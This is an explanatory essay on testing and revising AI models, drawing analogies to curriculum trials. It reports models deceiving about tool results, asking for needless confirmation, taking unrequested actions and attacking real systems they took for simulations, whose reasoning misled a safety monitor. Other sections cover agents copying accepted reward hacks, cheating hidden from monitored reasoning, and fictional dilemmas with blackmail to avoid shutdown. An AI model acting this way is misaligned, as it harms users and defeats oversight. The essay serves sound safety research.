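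There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models.

GPT-6 Astra is an example of how this makes good results hard to interpret. In a test inspired by the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI checked whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But Transformer called Astra "remarkably aware of being evaluated" and reported concern that it might be pretending to behave well. According to Forkast, Apollo found signs of test recognition in 41.1% of samples when Astra was reasoning at high effort. That figure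 is second-hand, and comparing it with the 20.6% from 2025 would mean little unless the tests were known to be the same.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar concession to it, that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The card also reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If a later model mentions tests less often, it may only have stopped writing down its suspicions that it is being tested.

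### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from what people actually typed. OpenAI researchers described such "production evaluations" in December 2025. According to the GPT-5.4 card, these evaluations could predict whether the rate of a fault would rise very significantly in use. The researchers also reported two deceptive habits of GPT-5.1, asking for unnecessary confirmation and using its web browser as a calculator while presenting the calculation as a search.

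Williams and colleagues developed the idea into a forecast that they could check after release:

1. Take recent conversations with the current model from users who allow such use, and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen message from the user.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Look for new kinds of fault in these replies, and count the known ones.
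5. After release, count the same faults in real conversations with the new model.

The forecasts predicted the direction of large changes well. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replaying conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in seven, about as many as guessing would get. The median error in the forecast rates was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

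For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every fault would stay as common as in GPT-5.2, though they were closer for 11 of the 20 faults. The table gives a few of the forecasts, good and bad, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
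| Asking for unnecessary confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting a calculation as a web search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for invented tool results is impressive because they tripled, which a forecast of no change would have missed. The last forecast was 21 times too low. A developer who trusted it would have thought the fault it covered was nearly gone when that fault was also about to triple.

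OpenAI could not have acted on these exact numbers, because Williams and colleagues improved the method after GPT-5.4 came out and froze the new forecasts before looking at the outcomes. In the card published at release, OpenAI relied on an earlier version of the method and concluded that very significant increases in bad behaviour were unlikely, especially in the most concerning categories. By the later count, three of the five faults in the table became at least two and a half times as common, though even the most frequent appeared in about one reply in 300.

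To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the replay itself. They found that the replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the product's surroundings, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked caused less error than the imperfect imitation of the product. That might not hold for a model with very different abilities from the one before it.

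Replaying conversations also has limits that better engineering won't remove. OpenAI says the method can't measure faults that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Its analysis also left out business customers and conversations with attached files. And because the user is no longer there, a replay can't show whether they would misunderstand the new reply or what they would ask next.

Replaying an agent's work is harder because its tools must return a result after each action. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff and had another AI simulate what each tool would have returned. A judge shown one real and one simulated run initially picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original run, the code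 and records of past tool results, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI says that the method has informed safeguards and release decisions, but it gives no example of a problem fixed as a result. In its test on staff coding tasks, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, and OpenAI doesn't say in its published account what it did about this. It later reported that GPT-5.6 took or attempted actions that users had not asked for, though rarely. On more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra then received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes throughout its training, but the Hugging Face incident happened in between and may have prompted those changes more than any forecast did.

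The clearest link between real use and a change comes from inside OpenAI. The company says its staff's experience with Astra shaped the safeguards for the public version, including a monitoring system based on the one it used internally.

Outsiders can't replay private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examined public ones. Williams and colleagues tested 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. An outside auditor could use them as a rough check, but not to settle a close decision.

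### Real systems that models took for simulations

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. In 2026 Anthropic described models that behaved badly, in some cases while insisting that real systems were simulated.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, covers four break-ins that happened during security tests. Anthropic had reported three of them in July, but its first search had missed the fourth. In each case, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, although a mistake had left it connected.

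In July Anthropic thought that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it regretted relying so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. Its researchers had gone back to points in the record of Claude Mythos 5, changed the evidence and let the model continue. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to admit that it might do harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown individual pieces of the same evidence without the history, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic called this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence to justify continuing.

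The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real and decided it was a complete replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but it carried on in most reruns from that part of the record.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the situation and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as fake in some way, correctly this time. The results therefore can't show how often these models would harm systems they thought were real, but they do show that the models sometimes treat a simulation as permission to cause harm. That is dangerous in a model that can't reliably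 tell when it is in a simulation.

Training may encourage models to mistake real situations for simulations. Many of Anthropic's training exercises are simulated, so a model that guesses it is in a simulation is often right. This habit does no damage unless someone has left an exercise connected to real systems.

Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of anything this severe. They had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no solution within the rules, though they do now. The model's reasoning also misled a monitoring system, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't.

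Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on exercises that rewarded it for accepting that it couldn't complete a task. The other did not, and its training also penalised unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. As with OpenAI's sycophantic update, people who tried the product preferred the version with the worse hidden fault.

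### Agents that copy one another

Tests usually examine one model working alone, but companies increasingly use agents in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models and recorded the predictions for each experiment in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the automatic checks was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions were not to tailor their code to the checks and to report any task they couldn't complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote code just to satisfy the faulty check.

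Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

That contrast probably exaggerates the influence of the teammate. These teams produced their own cheats, and a problem that led one agent to cheat may have been more likely to lead others to cheat too. Vaid also found that a single sentence, saying that code passing the checks would be accepted, led lone agents to cheat in 30 of 68 cases. A later experiment planted cheats in the record, so they no longer depended on the problem, and the effect was still very large. One accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 44% to 96% in the model used for most of the research, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in another OpenAI model.

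Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. They had learned a method that worked, even though it was labelled as rejected. Warnings from honest agents were more effective if they came early. With one cheater in the record and no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and two after a second. Once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

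Testing agents one at a time can badly underestimate a fault like this. If each of 16 agents has a 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.93^16, or about 69%. If the system accepts that cheat and 94% of the others copy it, a fault that looked uncommon in tests affects most of the team. This calculation treats the agents as independent at first, which they aren't quite. A developer could easily check the real figure before release by showing the model an accepted cheat.

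The result doesn't apply to every model or every kind of work. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the models' ranking may depend on the setting. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating also didn't always last. In networks of 256 agents, it spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

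### How different is this from a school trial?

The effects of teaching materials also depend on context. Scriven noted that a curriculum can affect pupils in ways that their earlier results don't predict. The effect of *Sesame Street* depended on whether an adult watched with the child, but its makers didn't conclude that trials were useless.

AI models are used with changing instructions, tools, users and teammates, so their trials need to be more varied. A developer can repeat a test with a customer's system prompt, at the end of a long conversation or with a dishonest teammate. These trials will never cover every combination, just as a textbook publisher can't visit every classroom, but they are still worth running.

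Pupils and teachers can behave differently when they know they are in a trial, but the textbook they are trying out stays the same. AI models are new in that the product itself can also recognise a test and behave differently. A developer who trains a model to pass a test may unintentionally teach it to recognise the test.

Also, unlike the author of a lesson, the developer of a general-purpose model has no list of what people will use it for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures will inevitably appear only when people use a model in the full range of real situations, and describes using AI to find them from users' responses. A user who writes "that's not what I asked for" has reported a fault that the developer may not have anticipated.

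Both differences strengthen the case for trying a chatbot out with ordinary users. People who bring their own questions use it for purposes the developer didn't think of, and their conversations are unlikely to look like tests because most of them are real use. Agents are harder to try out, because a safe trial has to keep them away from real systems without looking artificial. Williams and colleagues managed this fairly well for coding, where the simulator could run many commands on a stored copy of the code. An agent that deals with customers would need simulated customers, and simulated patients have proved a poor guide to real ones.

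## Whether revising a model removes the fault that was found

Students usually learned more from lessons revised after a tryout than from the drafts. AI models are harder to revise, because the same parameters produce every answer. Further training that improves a model's medical advice may also change how it writes poems or responds to insults.

### Why a fix can spread

Training proceeds in small steps. At each step, a computer works out which change to the parameters would increase the error on the training examples fastest. That direction is called the gradient, and the computer moves the parameters a little the opposite way. Let g_fix be the gradient for the fault that the developer wants to remove, and g_other the gradient for some other behaviour. A small step of size η then changes the error on the other behaviour by about

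−η (g_fix · g_other)

If the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, the product in brackets is positive and the fix also improves the other behaviour; if they point in roughly opposite directions, the fix makes it worse. For two paragraphs in a book the product would be zero, because editing one doesn't change the words in the other. In a model it is rarely exactly zero, and a developer can't calculate it for a behaviour that nobody has thought to measure.

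*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after a model was trained on examples of cheating that did only minor harm, its successful cheating on tasks where cheating did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The tasks were all artificial and similar in structure, which probably made it easier for the habit to spread. A company could accidentally train a product to cheat if its grader accepted solutions that only looked right.

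### Four ways to fix a fault

Retraining is only one of a developer's options. The speeds below are rough, and come mostly from the cases already described.

| Fix | Speed | Reach | Likely side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions in the system prompt | Hours or days | Only products that use those instructions | The model may ignore them or overdo them |
| A filter on requests or answers | Days or weeks | Everything that passes through the filter | Blocks some harmless requests; leaves the model as it was |
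| Further training | Weeks or months, often until the next release | Every product that uses the new version | May change other behaviour or hide the fault |
| A change to the product | A day for a simple repair, longer for a redesign | Users of that product | May remove something people liked, such as long conversations |

Adding an instruction is the easiest revision to try, but its effect can be hard to predict. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of test results for Claude Mythos Preview, compares how often models cheated on impossible tasks with and without an instruction not to cheat. On coding problems, the instruction cut Mythos Preview's rate from 37.5% to 20% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 45% to 37.5%. On tasks that involved operating a computer, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24% to 31.6%. The rise may have been chance, but a developer who had tested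 the instruction only on coding problems would have expected it to help.

Filters suit faults that are recognisable in the text. A filter can catch instructions for making a weapon, but it would struggle to detect a missing question about when a headache began. A change to the product might work better there, such as a short symptom form that users fill in before the conversation. The form wouldn't improve the model's questioning, but users might get better advice.

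Companies often combine these methods. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) deals separately with training, safeguards that operate while the model is in use, action against accounts, and restricted access. A quick fix can also give a company time to retrain the model, but if it stops the complaints, the retraining may never happen.

### A fault the model stopped mentioning

OpenAI treats monitoring models' written reasoning as one of its layers of defence, alongside safety training and tests of behaviour. If the reasoning reveals a plan to cheat, penalising the model for it seems an obvious remedy.

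In a small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's report. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent during training, but solutions with the characteristics of cheating became 26% more common, and the share of cheats that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who looked only at the first figure would have thought the penalty was working.

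If a model cheats at rate f and its reasoning mentions a fraction d of the cheats, someone reading the reasoning sees cheating at a rate of

f × d

so a penalty can improve the visible result by lowering either number. In Google's run, d fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. If the 26% rise reflects actual cheating, f went up while visible cheating fell by about 10%, and silent cheating roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning it in the penalised run. Google did not use the penalised run for any released model, and one small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gave this result as an example of why Google does not penalise models for what they write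 in their reasoning.

Research from MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, found that even a model trained only to give safe-looking answers may start to produce safe-looking reasoning. The habit can carry over from answers to reasoning, and safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking answer more likely, so that training rewards both. The researchers propose two countermeasures that kept the reasoning easier to monitor and improved performance compared with ordinary training.

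Some pressures on reasoning have nothing to do with safety. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes an experiment in which a length penalty made a model tracking coin flips use abbreviations too ambiguous to follow. Some models also need to write less. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

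Users' ratings could hide a fault in a similar way. Suppose people give a thumbs-down whenever a model admits it isn't sure about a drug dose. Training on those ratings might stop both the admissions and the complaints without improving the model's knowledge of doses.

### Training on the test

A fault can also disappear from one test but remain elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found this in *Teaching Claude Why*, when they tried to correct Claude's behavior in fictional ethical dilemmas. The AI in these stories could sabotage research, frame someone for a crime, or blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

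To remove the fault, the researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on answers in which the AI behaved well. They later trained it on conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. The table gives the amount of training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
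|---|---|---|
| None of the following | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone had surprisingly little effect. The examples worked much better when the AI in them also explained why it was refusing. To get these explanations, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions about honesty and respect for rules while it wrote the answers, then deleted the instructions before training.

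Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Training on the advice conversations matched the best result from the dilemmas with a twenty-eighth of the data, and did better on an audit. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Without that step, misbehaviour in the test dilemmas was 19%.

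A released model followed the same pattern. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

A developer who trains a model on users' complaints could easily make the same mistake. The revised model would handle the original complaints well, and the company would close them. But the model would still have the underlying fault, and the company would have one fewer way to detect it. Kutasov and colleagues think direct training is sensible for a narrow problem, such as a single trick for getting past a model's refusals. But it isn't always obvious which problems are narrow. A model that invents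 a court case may have a gap in its legal training, or it may make things up on any subject when it doesn't know the answer.

Knowing what caused a fault makes it easier to judge whether revising the model has removed it. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, while the dilemmas required the model to act through tools. Adding tool descriptions to existing training exercises reduced misbehaviour in the dilemmas, even though the tools were of no use in those exercises. The dataset left out of Claude Opus 4 was an easier case, because Anthropic could put it back.

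By December, Lindsey was still writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the earlier results, in which one method carried over well and another didn't. Anthropic used the better methods on its production models from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, yet later Claude models still broke into real systems during security tests. Kutasov and colleagues had doubted that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training exercises encouraged cheating.

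### If fixing becomes cheap

Other research from Anthropic's fellowship programme is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe an experiment in August 2026 in which AI agents looked for ways to correct ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and invented claims. The agents worked on small open models with two to seven billion parameters.

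For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received its scores on three to five tests and tried again. The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If the method raised a model's score from 0.6 to 0.9 on a test where a perfect score was 1, it had closed 75% of the gap. The researchers combined the test results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. With three tests, closing 90% of the gap on two and none on the third gives an overall score of zero, whereas an ordinary average would give 60%. An agent therefore had to improve the score on every test to do well.

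For each of the ten faults, the model revised with the best method also did better than the original on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost every comparison, to conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the fault. The agents had to avoid significantly damaging the models' general abilities, which ruled out the simplest bad fixes.

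Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the computers that trained the models. The human researchers in the study received $150 an hour. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and the humans closed 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison wasn't fair. The humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't improve it after seeing the results, while the agents' winning result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which involved some luck.

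If the result holds for frontier models, a company with good tests for a fault could correct it with little effort, and would be limited mainly by how well it could find and define faults. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine them. Easy repairs wouldn't have prevented the release of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, because none of the release tests measured its sycophancy. They would make tryouts more valuable, since a company could fix more of the faults that tryouts revealed.

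The results on poor generalisation don't refute this argument, but they show that defining a fault takes more than one example. When the agents worked on only one test, their improvements did not generalise either, so a single complaint is a poor definition of a fault. The developer needs several different examples, preferably from different sources, and has to keep some of them out of training. A tryout is a good source of such examples, because forty people with the same problem will describe it in many different ways.

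More seriously, the faults that tryouts are best at finding are often the hardest to test for automatically. To test whether a new version copes better when patients leave out symptoms, someone has to leave them out, and simulated patients were a poor substitute for real ones. Agents can't try hundreds of fixes if each one has to be tested with a new group of people.

A fault that is easy to measure may still be hard to fix. Cheating on programming tasks is easier to measure than most faults, but MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) documents it in one model after another. Early in the year, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one set of tasks. In June, an AI auditor judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on another test had come from looking up a known answer. These figures come from different tests, so they can't show a trend. In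 December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat. If the report is right, developers can reduce the fault, but it took them much longer than 48 hours.

Agents that look for fixes may cheat too. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* presents three cases from the organisation Arcadia Impact. In these cases, models told to raise a score sometimes cheated brazenly, and the scores often didn't measure what the task was meant to achieve. Chen and colleagues guarded against cheating with hidden tests and a second AI that checked the agents' code. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents could produce badly misleading evidence of safety even without trying to deceive. That danger is greatest for work that people find hard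 to check, so Chen and colleagues chose faults with established tests.

A comment on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a related problem with aircraft in the 1980s and 1990s. Planes flew into the ground even though their autopilots met their specifications, and engineers who kept checking the specifications couldn't see what was wrong. Outside researchers who studied how pilots used the equipment introduced ideas such as "mode confusion", where a pilot misunderstands what the autopilot is doing. Someone watching users can find a fault that has no name yet, whereas the agents in Chen's experiment started with ten faults that already had names and tests.

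Easy repairs therefore make it more worthwhile to find faults by any method, including red-teaming and searches of usage logs. They add the most to the value of tryouts for faults that appear only when somebody uses the product, but easy automated repair is also least certain to work on those faults.

### Fresh tests and fresh users

Suppose that in a trial a user tells a model about a sudden, terrible headache and a stiff neck, and the model recommends lying down in a dark room. The developer trains it on that conversation and a few close variations. The revised model responds to the original message by telling the user to get emergency help. But when another user writes that their head has been killing them since halfway through a film, that they can't bear to look at their phone and that it hurts to bend their neck, the model again recommends a dark room.

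This example is invented, but Kutasov and colleagues found that a much smaller change could affect a model's behavior. In one of their dilemmas, about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

A developer should therefore test the model on many new descriptions of the headache, written by people who haven't seen the training examples. By the same arithmetic as for rare faults in a limited release, a model that handles 20 new descriptions correctly could still fail 14% of the time, and the developer would need about 300 descriptions without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1%.

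The new tests should also include people who don't need an ambulance. A model that sends everyone with a headache to hospital would pass all 300 tests but wouldn't help someone who only has a hangover. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* measured both how models handled harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones that looked harmful. It also checked their behaviour on 50,000 randomly chosen prompts from real users. A broad sample like that may reveal side effects unrelated to the original complaint.

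The people from the first trial are worth inviting back to try the revised model because they can check whether the developer understood their complaint. But they now know more than an ordinary user. Someone who has learned in a debriefing that doctors care whether a headache came on suddenly will probably mention it next time, and the revised model will get credit for the user's improvement.

New users don't have that problem. The developer can randomly give half of them the old version and half the revised one, as Abedor did with lessons, and have a doctor check what each person decided to do. If both groups do equally well, the fault may have been rarer than the first trial suggested, or the new users may have been better at describing their symptoms. If the revised version does better, the developer still has to read its conversations for new faults.
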